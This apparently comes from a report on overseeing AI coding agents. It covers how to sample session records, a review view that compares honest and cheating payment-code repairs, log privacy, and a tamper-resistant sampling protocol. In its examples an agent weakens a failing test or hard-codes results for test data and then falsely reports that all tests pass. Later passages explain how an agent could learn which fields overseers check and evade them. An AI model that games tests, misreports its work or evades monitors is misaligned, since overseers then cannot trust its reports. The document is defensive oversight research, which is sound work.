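Reviewing 332 sessions at half an hour each takes 166 hours, or about a month of one person's work. If each record were half a million words long, reviewing all 332 would take roughly 10,000 hours. For long jobs, a person would therefore need an AI monitor's help, and the catch rate h would have to describe the person and the monitor together.

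Reading sessions at random is also likely to miss isolated incidents. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) calculates that checking a tenth of a collection almost always turns up at least one of 50 bad items, but finds a single bad item only 10 percent of the time. If one of 1,000 sessions is bad, reading 332 of them gives a 33 percent chance of catching it.

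### Choosing which records to read

Overseers can find more bad sessions by reading those that look suspicious. In the payment example, 145 of the month's 1,000 repairs involve a test edit, including all 50 bad ones. An overseer who can read 60 records would catch two or three bad repairs by choosing at random from the whole month, and about 19 by choosing from those 145.

But targeted reading finds only what the target covers. Suppose that 10 of the other 855 repairs contain a serious fault that involves no test edit. An overseer who reads only repairs with test edits will miss all of them. If the overseer set aside 10 readings a month for repairs chosen at random from the 855, it would take more than two years to reach a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. With 30 a month, it would take nine or ten months.

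*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends combining targeted and random selection for a related purpose, checking whether staff understand work that AI has done for them. Auditors would choose some items because they are important or novel, or because automated signs suggest that nobody reviewed them, and choose others at random so that results are comparable over time. The paper calculates that if a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. An overseer of well-behaved agents would expect a much lower failure rate.

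Reviewers should also sample sessions that were not automatically flagged, because otherwise they can't learn what the flags miss. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each set of tasks. True violations were so rare that the researchers struggled to find the 100 confirmed cases they wanted, and their estimates of how many violations the flags caught were imprecise.

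### A new view of the payment repairs

The table shows how these measures could change the first screen for records A and B. The step counts are invented.

| Field | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's message | "Fixed the bug, all 40 tests pass." | "Fixed the bug, all 40 tests pass." |
| Files changed | Retry code | Retry code, one test |
| Checks removed from tests | 0 | 1: number of charges on a bank transfer |
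| That test's result before the edit | – | Failed |
| Agent's last test run | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Original tests on the new code, run by the platform | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Irreversible commands | 0 | 0 |
| Outside computers contacted | None | None |
| Steps not shown | 50 of 57 | 52 of 59 |

Each entry would link to the matching part of the record. The most useful addition would probably be for the platform to run the original tests on the finished code, using a copy the agent can't edit, so that weakening a test would no longer improve the score.

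An overseer who reads only the closing message can't distinguish the two items in any pair in the next table. The new view shows some of the differences immediately, but the overseer has to open a link to see the others.

| Pair | First screen | After opening the links |
|---|---|---|
| Record A and record B | Separate | Separate |
| An agent that ran the tests and one that only said so | Separate | Separate |
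| A repair that secretly uploads customer data and one that doesn't | Separate | Separate |
| Record B and an honest update of the same test after a change in requirements | Merged | Separate if the view also fetches the requirement |
| A complete repair and one that fails for a payment type that no test covers | Merged | Separate only if the reader notices the gap in the code |
| A test weakened on purpose and one weakened by mistake | Merged | Often merged |

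The honest test update looks like record B on the first screen because both remove a check from a failing test, and in both cases the original test fails on the new code. Each month, the overseer would therefore have to open all 145 repairs that include a test edit, which would take a little over seven hours at three minutes each. About a third of those repairs would be bad.

The first screen's worst case on this list is still zero. A field listing payment types that the new code handles but no test covers could distinguish the two cases in the fifth pair, if the team can compute it reliably. Nobody has tested this view with real overseers. A test using matched pairs would show whether they use the new fields as intended.

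### Attention, privacy and trade secrets

Each extra field takes time to read and can raise false alarms. If ten fields each independently give a warning in 2 percent of good sessions, about 18 percent of good sessions will have at least one warning. For the payment team, that means over 170 honest repairs flagged each month. *Vibe-GUIDE* recommends giving people the facts they need when they have a decision to make, rather than just showing them more. A designer could follow this advice by hiding fields that are zero, provided the view still shows that the program checked them.

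The order of the fields may also matter. AI monitors that were given a solution's final answer tended to rely on it instead of checking the reasoning, and people could plausibly do the same with a score of "40 of 40". Showing the test edit before the score might reduce this reliance, though no study has tested this on an oversight interface.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with full records. Khan and Kumar K S found text resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 log entries, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Agents had repeated some of it in their own messages and commands. Soei removes such text before it stores anything. By default, it also leaves out messages, commands and the content of edits. The stored record contained no text matching the patterns used to find those entries, but it identifies files only by hashes of their paths. With only that stored record, an overseer could see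 that the agent in record B changed a second file, but not that the file was a test or how the agent changed it.

One compromise is to show computed fields to every overseer and store the full records separately, where only a few people can open them and each access is logged. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* also calls for selective logging and controlled access. Restricting access protects users less well than deleting the content, and reading records at random means that someone will occasionally read those of people who did nothing wrong.

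A company that hides its models' reasoning could still compute fields from it without revealing the text. For example, it could report that the reasoning mentioned a failing test just before the agent edited that test. The overseer would have to trust the company's program or have an auditor check a sample of its results.

Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol to prevent a company from picking a flattering sample. The company first registers a hash of every item with several independent servers. An unpredictable public source of random numbers then determines which items it must reveal. If the company changes an item after registering it, the hash no longer matches. The protocol also limits repeated draws, which would make bad items easier to hide. If ten of a company's 1,000 items were bad and it had to reveal 100 items, it would escape detection 35 percent of the time with one draw,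 and 88 percent of the time if it could secretly make five draws and publish the best. The protocol can't show that the company registered all its records, so an auditor needs another way to check for missing ones.

### Agents that learn the fields

If an agent has information that its overseer checks for changed tests, it can cheat without changing any. For example, it could add a rule to the payment code that returns the right result only for the test data. The new view would show no test edits and 40 of 40 original tests passed, as it does for record A.

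Rewarding clean fields during training makes this more likely, just as rewarding perfect scores encourages agents to weaken tests. Developers can reduce this incentive by using the fields for oversight but not for reward. They can also stop agents from changing the tools used to evaluate them. In Lin and colleagues' system, the agent that edits the coding agent's tools can't write to the scoring program or the records of past runs, so it can't raise the score by disabling the scorer.

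Keeping some fields secret might help for a while, but an agent may infer them from which sessions its overseers reject. The overseers also need to know what their view covers. Reading randomly chosen sessions in full is harder to evade because it doesn't depend on a fixed set of fields. The agent would have to make the bad sessions look acceptable to someone who reads everything, including the rule that recognizes test data. When a reader finds a new trick, the designer can add it to the list of distinctions and test the view again.
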